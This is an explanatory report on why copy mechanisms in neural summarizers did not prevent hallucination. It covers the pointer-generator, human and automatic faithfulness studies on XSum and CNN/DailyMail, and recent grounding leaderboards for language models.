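# Why copy mechanisms alone do not stop hallucination in summaries, and what else keeps generated text grounded in its source

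## What is a copy mechanism, and what was it meant to fix?

Automatic summarization programs write a short version of a text that keeps its main content. Some include a copy mechanism, which makes words from the original text more likely to appear in the summary. Researchers began building copy mechanisms into neural summarizers in 2016, largely because the networks of that period garbled names, figures and uncommon words. The mechanisms reduced these errors but did not stop the programs from hallucinating, which means writing claims that the original text does not support.

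In this report, the source is the document that the program summarizes, and the reference summary is one written by a person. The program learns to reproduce the reference summary, and researchers usually score the program's output against it.

An extractive summarizer builds its summary from passages copied from the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive summarizer writes partly in new words, so it can paraphrase, shorten and merge. But Cao (2021) points out in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* that extractive summaries mostly agree with the source because every sentence comes from it, while abstractive models are prone to producing text that is statistically likely but inconsistent with the source.

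A summary is faithful if it states only what the source states or implies, and factual if what it states is true, whether or not the source contains the information. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any span of a summary that the source does not support, so paraphrases and sound inferences do not count. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents or wrongly combines material from the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that can be neither found in the source nor inferred from it.

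Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, but as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, so the error is intrinsic. Another model wrote "Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions no Nigel, so that error is extrinsic. The BBC's reference summary dates the election to 2016, a year the article never gives. That detail is also extrinsic, so it is unfaithful to the article even though it is factual.

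### How the network reads and writes

The design behind these summarizers, the sequence-to-sequence model, came from machine translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) joined two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a running state from each item to the next. The encoder compressed the input sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers). The decoder started from that vector and generated the output word by word.

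At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary, given the input and the words already written. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its words. A special end symbol counts as a word, so the model can stop. A separate procedure, called decoding, turns these probabilities into text. The usual method is beam search, which keeps a handful of partial outputs, extends each with every possible next word, and discards all but the most probable results.

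Squeezing a whole input through one vector of fixed length works badly when the input is long. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed that bottleneck with attention. Their encoder keeps one vector for every source word. Before writing each output word, the model scores every source position for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the source vectors. In the form that later summarizers used, the calculation at step t is:

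e_i = v · tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + b)

a_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

c_t = Σ_i a_i h_i

Here h_i is the encoder's vector for the i-th source word, s_t is the decoder's current state, and v, W_h, W_s and b are learned parameters. The weights a_i form the attention distribution, and the average c_t is the context vector. The decoder uses c_t and s_t to compute P_vocab, its probability distribution over the vocabulary.

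High attention on a source word mixes more of that word's vector into the average, but doesn't guarantee that the word appears in the summary. With attention on "victorious" and "win", the decoder may well write "beat". Such substitutions are useful for paraphrasing, but they are risky when the source word is a surname.

Training uses many articles with reference summaries. At each step, the network receives the article and the preceding words of the reference, and assigns a probability to the reference's next word, w*. The loss for the step is −log P(w*), which is small when that probability is near one and large when it is near zero. Training minimizes the average loss over all steps, which maximizes the probability of the reference summary.

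This loss does not compare statements with the article. If the model gives the reference word a probability of 0.1, the loss is the same whether the other 0.9 went to a good synonym or to a false name. Maynez and colleagues note more generally that word-level likelihood training does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

### Two collections of news

These networks need hundreds of thousands of examples, and most research on faithful summarization gets them from two news datasets.

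Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) built the CNN/DailyMail summarization dataset from an existing question-answering collection in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*. The two news sites print a few bullet points with each story. The team restored these bullets to their original order and treated them as a multi-sentence summary. The training set has about 287,000 article-summary pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53.

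The other dataset is XSum, short for "extreme summarization". Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. They used each article's introductory sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. The references average 23 words and reuse much less of the source's wording than those in CNN and DailyMail. In XSum, 36% of the words in the references do not occur in the source, compared with 17% in CNN and DailyMail. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are 83% and about 54%.

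XSum uses the opening sentence of each news article as its summary. Journalists write that sentence to introduce the story rather than to condense the paragraphs below it, so it may well contain a first name or a date that appears nowhere else in the article.

### Names the network could not write

*Pointing the Unknown Words* (Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) describes two weaknesses of a fixed vocabulary. The first is the unknown-word problem. To save computation, the vocabulary holds only the most frequent words in the training text, and a single placeholder token stands for all others, so the model can never write a name outside the vocabulary. The second is the rare-word problem, in which the network learns poor representations of words that are in the vocabulary but seldom occur in training. A larger vocabulary eases the first problem but mostly adds more rare words.

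Both weaknesses appear in the example that made copying well known, from *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017). The source, a CNN report from the day after Muhammadu Buhari won Nigeria's presidency, says his administration is confident it can "thwart criminals and others contributing to nigeria's instability". A sequence-to-sequence model with attention but no copying wrote the placeholder twice where "muhammadu buhari" belonged, then wrote that his administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". The name was outside the model's vocabulary of 50,000 words. "Thwart" was in the vocabulary but rare, and the model replaced it with a more common word that nearly reversed the meaning.

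In other outputs, the same model wrote that Porto had beaten Bayern Munich 2–0 in a match that Porto lost 6–1, and it changed the number of children in a British plan to double free childcare from 600,000 to 25. In a summary of a story about attacks in Egypt's northern Sinai, it added a U.N. peacekeeping force that the article does not mention. See and colleagues suspect that the training data linked such forces to that region. When they tried a vocabulary of 150,000 words, the scores went down slightly.

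Later models solve part of this problem without a copy mechanism. They break text into word pieces, from which they can assemble a name that did not appear in their training data. Cao notes that this technique was not yet widely used when researchers turned to pointing. By 2021 the leading summarizers were Transformers, networks that rely on attention throughout, pretrained on large amounts of text. Current language models descend from them. The pointer-generator is therefore a historical system, but it is still the clearest example of what copying can and cannot do.

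### From pointing to copying

*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) used attention to select input items in geometry problems before the idea was applied to text. One such problem is to list which of a set of points lie on the outer boundary. The answer consists of positions in the input, so the number of possible outputs changes with every problem and a fixed vocabulary doesn't work. The pointer network uses the attention weights as the output distribution instead of using them for averaging, so the position with the highest weight is the most likely answer. With 50 points, it found exactly the right boundary in 72.6% of cases, compared with 38.9% for a model with ordinary attention.

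A pure pointer network can output only items from its input, so a summarizer built this way could never use a word that isn't in the article. The work of 2016 developed ways to combine pointing with ordinary generation.

Two overlapping teams, Nallapati and colleagues and Gulcehre and colleagues, used a switch, a small network that determines at each step whether to generate a word from the vocabulary or copy the word at a position in the source. Nallapati and colleagues said they aimed to balance being "faithful to the original source", for names and unknown words, with being creative elsewhere. During training, they set the switch to copy only when the reference word was outside the vocabulary or, in some experiments, when it was a named entity.

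The gains in summarization were small. Gulcehre and colleagues raised the main word-overlap score from 34.87 to 35.19 on a collection of news headlines. One likely reason for the small gain is that the training data contained only 2.7 pointers per 100 examples, so the mechanism was rarely needed. A version that pointed to entities had 161 per 100, but its gain was no larger. The team suspected this was because its preprocessing had replaced the names with numbered codes, which removed most of the difficulty.

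Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, did without a switch. In their model, CopyNet, every vocabulary word gets a score for being generated and every source word gets a score for being copied. All the scores go into one normalization, so the two ways of producing a word compete for the same total probability. CopyNet also feeds the location of the word it has just copied into its next step, which favours the word that follows in the source and lets it copy whole runs. On short Chinese news items its word-overlap score was 35.0, compared with 26.8 for an attention model without copying. (Both figures are for models that work with words; with single characters they were 34.4 and 29.9.)

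### The pointer-generator

See and colleagues kept the explicit switch but made it soft, and left the network to learn for itself when to copy. At each step the model computes a generation probability from the context vector c_t, the decoder state s_t and the vector x_t of the previous word:

p_gen = σ(w_c · c_t + w_s · s_t + w_x · x_t + b_ptr)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The three w vectors and b_ptr are learned.

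The probability of writing a word w then follows from adding up the ways in which it can arise. With probability p_gen the model generates, and in that case w has probability P_vocab(w). With probability 1 − p_gen the model copies, and then the chance of w is the attention on w, summed over every position i at which it occurs in the source:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × Σ a_i, summed over all i where w_i = w

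P_vocab and the attention weights each sum to one, so their mixture does too. The mixture covers an extended vocabulary, which is the fixed list plus every word in the article. If a name in the article is not on the fixed list, P_vocab is zero, but the model can still output the name through the attention term. The attention term is zero for words that are not in the article, so the model can only produce them by generation.

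Take the point in the Nigeria summary where the model must choose between "thwart" and "destabilize". The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose P_vocab is 0.30 for "destabilize" and 0.01 for "thwart", that 0.6 of the attention is on "thwart" in the article, and that p_gen is 0.2. "Destabilize" does not occur in the article, so:

P(destabilize) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06

P(thwart) = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.482

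Copying makes "thwart" eight times as probable as "destabilize", which would otherwise have been thirty times as probable as "thwart". With the other numbers unchanged, "thwart" stays more probable as long as p_gen is below about 0.67. Above that, the wrong word, "destabilize", is more probable again. The result also depends on the attention, since the mechanism copies whatever word the attention rests on, right or wrong.

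The network learns to copy without anyone labelling when it should. If the next reference word is "thwart", the loss is −log 0.01, about 4.6, for the model that can only generate, and −log 0.482, about 0.73, for the mixture. Training can lower the loss by moving attention to the right source word and by reducing p_gen, and it does both wherever the reference repeats words from the article.

This free choice is the main difference from the switches of 2016. Because "thwart" was in the vocabulary, a switch trained to point only for unknown words would not have been trained to point to it, and the error would have remained. The copy mechanism also adds only 1,153 parameters to the model's 21.5 million. The copying model needed fewer than 230,000 training steps, while the baseline took about 600,000.

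The paper's other addition, coverage, is meant to reduce repetition, because the copying model without it often wrote the same sentence two or three times. Coverage keeps a running total of the attention each source word has received, uses that total in the next attention calculation, and penalizes the model for attending to the same words again.

### What copying improved

See and colleagues scored their systems on CNN/DailyMail with ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a generated summary and the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

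| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, no copying | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

Copying added about five points of ROUGE-1 and coverage added another three, putting the full model well ahead of the best earlier abstractive system. It still scored slightly lower than a program that prints the first three sentences of the article.

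These gains are little evidence of accuracy, because ROUGE compares the summary only with the reference, not with the source. A summary that gets a name wrong may lose just one word of overlap. ROUGE can also give an accurate paraphrase a score of zero. See and colleagues note that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid summary of one of their articles, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

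They judged accuracy by reading the outputs, not by counting errors over a sample. They reported that the copying model handled unknown words easily and almost always copied factual details correctly, and that there were "no fabrications". The examples they print show a clear improvement over the baseline, but the Nigeria example does not fully support their assessment. The copying model without coverage wrote that Buhari plans to "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". In the article, corruption has plagued Nigeria as a whole, and Buhari promises to curb violence in the northeast. The model combined details from the source in a way the source does not support, so this is an intrinsic hallucination. The version with coverage got the passage right.

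CopyNet had made a worse error a year earlier. According to one Chinese news item, it was too early for magnesium batteries to go into mass production and replace lithium ones. CopyNet generated a summary in which mass-produced magnesium batteries would replace lithium ones, even though most of the summary's words appear in the item.

The amount the pointer-generator copies also depends on the reference summaries it is trained on. When trained on CNN/DailyMail, it takes more than 85% of its four-word sequences from the article. When Narayan and colleagues trained the same architecture on XSum, that share fell to 4%, and more than a quarter of the single words it generated were not in the article. This XSum-trained model generated "Nigel Goldsmith" from an article that names Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative who had only won the right to stand for mayor of London. Its full sentence described him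 as the leader of UKIP, a rival party, and the newly elected mayor.

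## How often do summarizers add unsupported content, with and without copying?

"Nigel Goldsmith" shows that a copying model can invent a name, but one example can't show how often such errors occur. To measure that, a person or a program has to compare many summaries with their sources. Researchers do this in four main ways, which can give widely different results for the same summaries.

### Four ways to count unsupported content

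Researchers test the other methods against human annotation. Annotators read the source and the summary, mark every span that the source does not support, and may also label each span as intrinsic or extrinsic. This shows where the errors are and how much of the summary they cover, but it is slow and expensive, and annotators disagree about borderline cases. In a simpler version, annotators judge only whether a whole sentence is faithful. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found in a pilot of this version that workers often disagreed about incoherent sentences, such as one in which Chelsea beat Chelsea 5–3. In the main study, annotators therefore set aside meaningless sentences before judging the rest.

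Entailment classifiers automate the comparison. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so a source should entail a faithful summary. Researchers train the classifier on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Given a source and a summary, the classifier then returns a probability for each label. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between the probability of entailment and human judgements of faithfulness, compared with at most 0.20 for ROUGE. Other classifiers have done much worse, partly because they can predict entailment from shared words rather than shared meaning.

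Question-answering checks test whether the summary and the source agree on specific points. Durmus and colleagues' method, FEQA, hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence and uses a language model to write a question whose answer is the hidden phrase. A second model answers the question from the source alone. If the two answers have few words in common, the sentence is probably unfaithful. For instance, one summary stated that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a Premier League match. Asked who could return along with Reid, the second model found "Ross Wallace" in the article, which exposed the error. Both models can fail, however. In a manual review of 100 questions, the answering model behaved correctly on 78%.

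The newest method uses a large language model to judge whether the source supports everything in the summary. Some versions judge the summary as a whole, while others first split it into separate claims. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested several such judges on four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest average balanced accuracy, at 77.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful summaries that the judge passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

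### What annotators found in XSum summaries

The most detailed human count for a copying model comes from Maynez and colleagues. They drew 500 articles at random from the XSum test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, one being the BBC's reference and the others coming from four systems. Three annotators, all fluent in English and trained on two pilot studies, judged each of the 2,500 summaries. They were told to look only for hallucinations and ignore the summary's general quality.

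Only one of the four systems, the pointer-generator, had a copy mechanism. Narayan's team had designed TConvS2S for XSum. It uses convolutional layers, which process groups of neighbouring words, and also receives information about the article's topics. TranS2S and BertS2S are Transformers of the same size. TranS2S starts training from random weights, while BertS2S starts from the weights of BERT, a network Google had pretrained on a large body of text. The team also tried a summarizer based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but dropped it from the human study because of its poor ROUGE scores.

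A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. The table gives the percentage of the 500 summaries that fall in each category. A summary can contain both extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations, so those two columns add up to more than the column for summaries with either kind.

| Summaries | Faithful | Either kind of hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithful or factual |
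|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 24.7 | 75.3 | 63.3 | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 21.5 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 17.7 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 20.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 19.1 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 26.9 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 16.9 | 34.7 |
| BBC references | 23.1 | 76.9 | 73.1 | 7.4 | not assessed |

Three quarters of the copying model's summaries contained content the article did not support. The model had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations of the four systems, as expected of one that can copy names and numbers from the article, but it had the most intrinsic ones. Maynez and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is good at copying but cannot make the inferences needed to combine the copied content correctly.

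Most of the differences between the systems are too small to support a ranking. Out of 500 summaries, the pointer-generator had about four fewer with extrinsic hallucinations than BertS2S and about 15 more with intrinsic ones. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 1% level. For intrinsic hallucinations, the only significant differences were between the references and each of the four systems. For extrinsic hallucinations, the pointer-generator and BertS2S both did significantly better than the references, and the pointer-generator also did significantly better than TConvS2S.

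The pointer-generator's 8.2-percentage-point advantage over TConvS2S is the best evidence in this study that copying prevents invented material, but the two systems also differ in their basic architecture. TranS2S has no copy mechanism either, and the pointer-generator's 4.8-point lead over it was not significant.

The table is also conservative because all three annotators had to agree. The team sent every system summary marked with a hallucination to a second round of checking, which was 1,869 of 2,000, or 93%. Under the unanimous rule, the average for the four systems is about 77%. The annotators agreed reasonably well. Their labels for individual words scored between 0.67 and 0.73 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

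Counting summaries also doesn't show how much of each one is hallucinated. Annotators marked slightly fewer extrinsic spans in the pointer-generator's output than in that of the pretrained BertS2S (1,424 against 1,520, adding up all three annotators' marks). But the pointer-generator's hallucinated spans were longer, averaging 8.5 words against 6.1. By the paper's calculation, the pointer-generator produced about 12,100 words of extrinsic hallucination and BertS2S about 9,300.

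### The references, and hallucinations that are true

The BBC's own introductory sentences had a hallucination rate of 76.9%, slightly higher than the pointer-generator's. They contain few intrinsic hallucinations but many details missing from the rest of the article. Even the intrinsic hallucinations can be true. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two, a journalist who writes "President Obama" adds something the article doesn't state, but is right. A model that imitated the BBC's sentences perfectly would therefore have a hallucination rate of about 77%, although nearly all its additions would be true.

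The models' additions were rarely true. In the second round, annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google as well as the article. They did not check the reference summaries, which the team presumed to be factual. All three annotators accepted only 2.6% of the pointer-generator's 500 summaries as unfaithful but factual, or about 3.5% of its hallucinated summaries. For BertS2S, the figures were 7.8% and about 11%.

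Maynez and colleagues accept additions from background knowledge as long as they are true. By that standard, BertS2S's summaries were acceptable 34.7% of the time and the pointer-generator's 27.3%. The three systems without pretraining did not differ significantly from one another in factuality. A reader who wants to know only what the document states would reject the true additions too, which shrinks the gap between BertS2S and the pointer-generator to about two points.

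### What pretraining changed

The comparison between TranS2S and BertS2S is the study's closest to a controlled test of pretraining. Both models have 12 layers of the same dimensions, and neither has a copy module. The main difference is that BertS2S starts from BERT's weights, although its encoder and decoder also share parameters. From TranS2S to BertS2S, the share of hallucinated summaries fell from 79.3% to 73.1%, the share that were faithful or factual rose from 25.3% to 34.7%, and ROUGE-1 rose from 32.3 to 38.4.

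Maynez and colleagues suggest that pretraining may make the model more confident in predicting words from the document and may supply background knowledge that makes the remaining additions more accurate. Both explanations are plausible, and the second fits the higher share of true additions, but they did not test either one separately.

Pretraining therefore made a model without a copy module about as faithful as the copying model, and made its additions true more often. But nearly three quarters of its summaries still contained hallucinations.

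BertS2S also scored better on the team's automatic checks of the same summaries. The entailment classifier labelled 38.4% of the pointer-generator's summaries as entailed and 27.2% as contradictions, compared with 41.8% and 20.4% for BertS2S. In the question-answering check, the answer from the article matched the answer from the summary for 20.2% of the questions about the pointer-generator's output and 23.0% of those about BertS2S's. The pointer-generator's score is therefore 20%, 25% or 38%, depending on the method.

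### Leaving out copied sentences

On CNN/DailyMail, a copying model can often avoid errors by repeating a source sentence, which would improve its average score if those sentences were counted. Durmus and colleagues therefore removed every output sentence that was identical to a source sentence or an unbroken piece of one. They compared four models on CNN/DailyMail and three on XSum.

They sampled 1,000 of the remaining sentences for each model and dataset, and five annotators judged whether each one made sense. They then drew 200 sentences per model from those that at least four annotators called meaningful, and asked annotators whether the source supported them. The faithfulness score is the average percentage of annotators who answered "faithful", so it also counts partial agreement.

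Besides the pointer-generator, the team included two other systems with copying decoders. FastRL selects sentences and then rewrites them, while BottomUp first selects the words that the decoder may copy. BertSum has no copy module. It joins a pretrained BERT encoder to a Transformer decoder, and its encoder first learns to select important sentences for an extractive summary. The last column of the table gives the share of three-word sequences in the judged sentences that do not occur in the source, which measures how much their wording departs from it.

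| Dataset and model | Copy module | Faithfulness score (%) | New three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail: pointer-generator | yes | 70.1 | 13.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail: FastRL | yes | 68.3 | 49.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail: BottomUp | yes | 64.2 | 42.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail: BertSum | no | 95.0 | 39.2 |
| XSum: pointer-generator | yes | 40.3 | 97.1 |
| XSum: TConvS2S | no | 39.0 | 98.8 |
| XSum: BertSum | no | 60.5 | 97.6 |

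The model without a copy module was the most faithful on both datasets, by about 25 points on CNN/DailyMail and 20 on XSum. It was more faithful than the pointer-generator on CNN/DailyMail even though its sentences contained three times as many new word sequences as the pointer-generator's.

These results do not establish that removing a copy module makes a summarizer more faithful, because neither study switched off copying in an otherwise unchanged model. BertSum also has a pretrained encoder, a different architecture and additional training in choosing sentences, any of which could explain its lead. TConvS2S has neither pretraining nor copying, and it scored almost the same as the pointer-generator on XSum. Maynez and colleagues also found only a small difference in overall faithfulness between the two (24.7% against 21.5%). The studies do show that a copy module was not necessary for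 the best results of the time and did not guarantee good ones.

Removing the copied sentences also affected the models unequally, because about 70% of the pointer-generator's sentences on CNN/DailyMail were whole source sentences or unbroken pieces of them, compared with about 14% of BertSum's. If all of those were faithful, the scores for complete outputs, ignoring the few meaningless sentences, would be about 91% for the pointer-generator and 96% for BertSum. The pointer-generator's errors were concentrated in the minority of its sentences that did more than copy a passage.

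About 41% of those remaining sentences joined pieces of two or more source sentences, compared with 24% for BertSum, and joining is especially prone to error. This difference may explain part of the 25-point gap, although better handling of the same kinds of sentences could also contribute. This complication does not arise with XSum, because none of the models trained on it produced a sentence copied from a single source sentence.

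The dataset mattered at least as much as the model. The pointer-generator's score was 30 points lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, and BertSum's was 34 points lower. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail more often contradicted the article, while those trained on XSum more often added unsupported material. One XSum model generated a summary saying that the basketball player Lamar Odom had been found dead in a helicopter crash, although the article described his condition as unknown.

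On XSum, the pointer-generator's faithfulness score is 40% in the study by Durmus and colleagues, 15 points higher than in the annotation by Maynez and colleagues (25%). Differences in method can produce such a gap. Durmus and colleagues excluded meaningless sentences and averaged verdicts on whole sentences, whereas Maynez and colleagues kept every summary and looked for individual unsupported words.

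### Current language models

Newer language models, which have no separate copy module, have replaced all these systems. The source is part of the prompt, and the models repeat words from it using the same attention layers they use to generate other text. They also follow instructions, so a user can tell them to rely only on the document. Three public leaderboards track how well they do this.

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, has run its *Hallucination Leaderboard* since 2023. The original version used about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words. By August 2025 the lowest hallucination rates were between 0.6% and 0.8%, which left little room to tell the best models apart. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new articles cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and about half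 are technically complex.

Each model receives an article and an instruction to summarize it in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the information in it and making no inferences. A detection program called HHEM then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate covers only the articles that the model summarized. A separate answer rate shows what share of the articles that was, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by skipping difficult articles.

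On the new articles, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, among models that answered at least 95% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, a larger and more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. Vectara also reports rates above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with length. The increase in the lowest rate, from 0.6% to 3.3%, is therefore due more to the change in the test than to differences in the models.

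Human annotation suggests that recent models still make frequent errors on difficult articles. FaithBench, a dataset that Tamber and colleagues use, contains summaries of 75 articles by ten language models from 2024 or earlier. When each summary is classified by the most severe label that a majority of annotators gave, 396 of the 750 (53%) contained an unwanted hallucination. Another 84 contained only benign additions, which general knowledge supports but the article does not mention, 67 were doubtful, and 203 were fully consistent with the article. The articles were chosen because automatic detectors had disagreed about their summaries, so 53% is not a normal error rate. It does show that summarizers can fail often on hard articles even when the error rate on easy ones is below 1%.

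FaithJudge, Vectara's second leaderboard, uses these human labels to improve on a detector working alone. Its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, evaluates each new summary using other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. In a test on FaithBench, the judge flagged 81% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 87% of the consistent ones. The leaderboard also covers answers to questions and descriptions of businesses written from structured data, and it counts invalid responses as hallucinations.

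In 2025 the hallucination rate on FaithJudge was 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Vectara uses only one judge to save money, so the judge could score its own output too highly. Tamber and colleagues checked for this using three models as judges. Both o3-mini-high and a model from Meta ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash above o3-mini-high, while Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini-high narrowly above itself.

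Google DeepMind created the third leaderboard, FACTS Grounding. Its tasks include summarizing, answering questions and rephrasing, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*. Several language models act as judges, first rejecting responses that fail to do what the user asked, then checking whether the document fully supports each remaining response. The final score is the average of the judges' ratings. Google DeepMind (2025) released an extended version in December 2025. Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, holds the private part of the test and runs the models.

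*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports grounding scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 54.7% for Grok 4 and 36.2% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, which notes that Google built a test that its own model tops. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was first in grounding with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Some of the failures are responses that did not do what the user asked, so a score of 76% does not imply a 24% hallucination rate.

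These results cover models released up to the end of 2025, so they do not describe the leading models of late 2026. They also cannot be compared with the 2020 rates, because the tests differ.

| Test | Who runs it | Material | Who judges | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Google researchers | One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | Three people | Summaries in which all three marked the same word |
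| Vectara leaderboard | Vectara | Summaries of 7,700 varied articles | HHEM | Completed summaries that score below 0.5 |
| FaithJudge | Vectara | Summaries, answers and business descriptions | o3-mini-high, with human-labelled examples | Hallucinated or invalid responses |
| FACTS Grounding | Google DeepMind and Kaggle | Summaries, answers and rephrasings | Several language models | Responses that fulfil the request and are fully supported |

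The 2020 systems also had a different task. They learned to imitate BBC opening sentences, which routinely include outside information, and had no instruction to leave it out. Current models are told to use only the document. A fall from 75% to 3% would therefore reflect changes in the models, the articles, the task and the counting method. To measure how much the models improved, researchers would have to run old and new ones on the same articles, with the same instructions and annotators.

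### Do reasoning models do worse?

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, do better on many difficult problems, but several of the best known had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's new leaderboard. Some smaller and cheaper models stayed well below that. This comparison is the main evidence for the claim that reasoning harms grounded summarization.

The other leaderboards offer little evidence that reasoning models add more unsupported content. On FaithJudge, the reasoning model o3-mini-high had a hallucination rate of 12.5%, lower than GPT-4o's 15.9%, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had 9.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, had one of the lower rates. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than twice as high as o3, another reasoning model. Greater general ability did not always improve grounding. Gemini 3 Pro had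 a higher overall FACTS score than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower on grounding.

Vectara reports the pattern without explaining it. Models trained to draw conclusions may also do so in summaries, despite the instruction not to infer. A detector could mark those conclusions as unsupported even when they are sound. Reasoning models may also write more detailed summaries, which leave more room for error. Both explanations are speculative. The models on the leaderboard also differ in size and training, so a proper test would run the same model on the same articles with and without its reasoning steps.

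## Why can a summary made of copied words be false?

A summary can take every word from its source and still be false, because copying words does not preserve the relations between them. Durmus and colleagues give an example from BottomUp, the system that selects in advance which words its decoder may copy. The article begins, "The world's oldest person has died a few weeks after celebrating her 117th birthday." The next sentence gives her date of birth, March 5, 1898. BottomUp used that date as the date of her death, writing, "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898."

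All ten words in that output appear in the article, as do eight of the output's nine pairs of adjacent words. The only new pair is "died on", which turns the date of birth into a date of death. If the woman died shortly after her 117th birthday, she died in 2015.

One more copied word would have made the sentence true: "The world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, has died." This version has two word pairs that are not in the source, "person born" and "1898 has". A check that counted shared word pairs would therefore score the true sentence as less similar to the source than the false one.

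The pointer-generator's formula allows this kind of error because it scores single words, not the pairs they formed in the article. If the attention jumps from "died" in the first sentence to "on" in the second, "on" becomes likely, even though it belongs with "born" in the article. The decoder's state and the context vector carry some information about the surrounding words, so the network can learn to avoid bad jumps, but the copy mechanism does not force it to.

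The football summary described earlier has a similar fault. In the source sentence, the injured players who could return are Ross Wallace and Steven Reid. The model kept Reid but also wrote that Dean Marney could return. Marney's name is not in the printed source sentence, so it probably came from elsewhere in the article.

A model can join material from two source sentences into a statement that doesn't fit the source, an error Durmus and colleagues call incorrect concatenation. They found that it accounts for most of the unfaithful sentences from models trained on CNN/DailyMail. The misplaced material may be a person, a date or a quotation. In one article, the Duchess of Cambridge told well-wishers when her baby was due. The summary kept the words introducing her remark but followed them with a different quotation, about the duke's plans to attend commemorations.

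Looking up each name and date in the source will not catch such errors. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, scored summaries of 800 news, medical, legal and financial texts separately for named entities, relations (who did what to whom) and quantities. The average correlation between the three scores was only 0.148, so a good score for names is a poor guide to whether the relations are right. The study's design may partly explain the low correlation, because the scores also depend on agreement with a reference summary, and the team deliberately altered numbers and relations in one of the five sets of summaries.

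### Joining two sentences

*Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to shorten text. Compression removes or rephrases parts of a single sentence, while fusion merges content from two or more sentences into one. Compression is generally easier, because a program can often drop a minor clause and leave a sentence that is still grammatical and true. In fusion, the program must also connect the sentences correctly, for example by working out whether "the singer" in one is the man named in the other.

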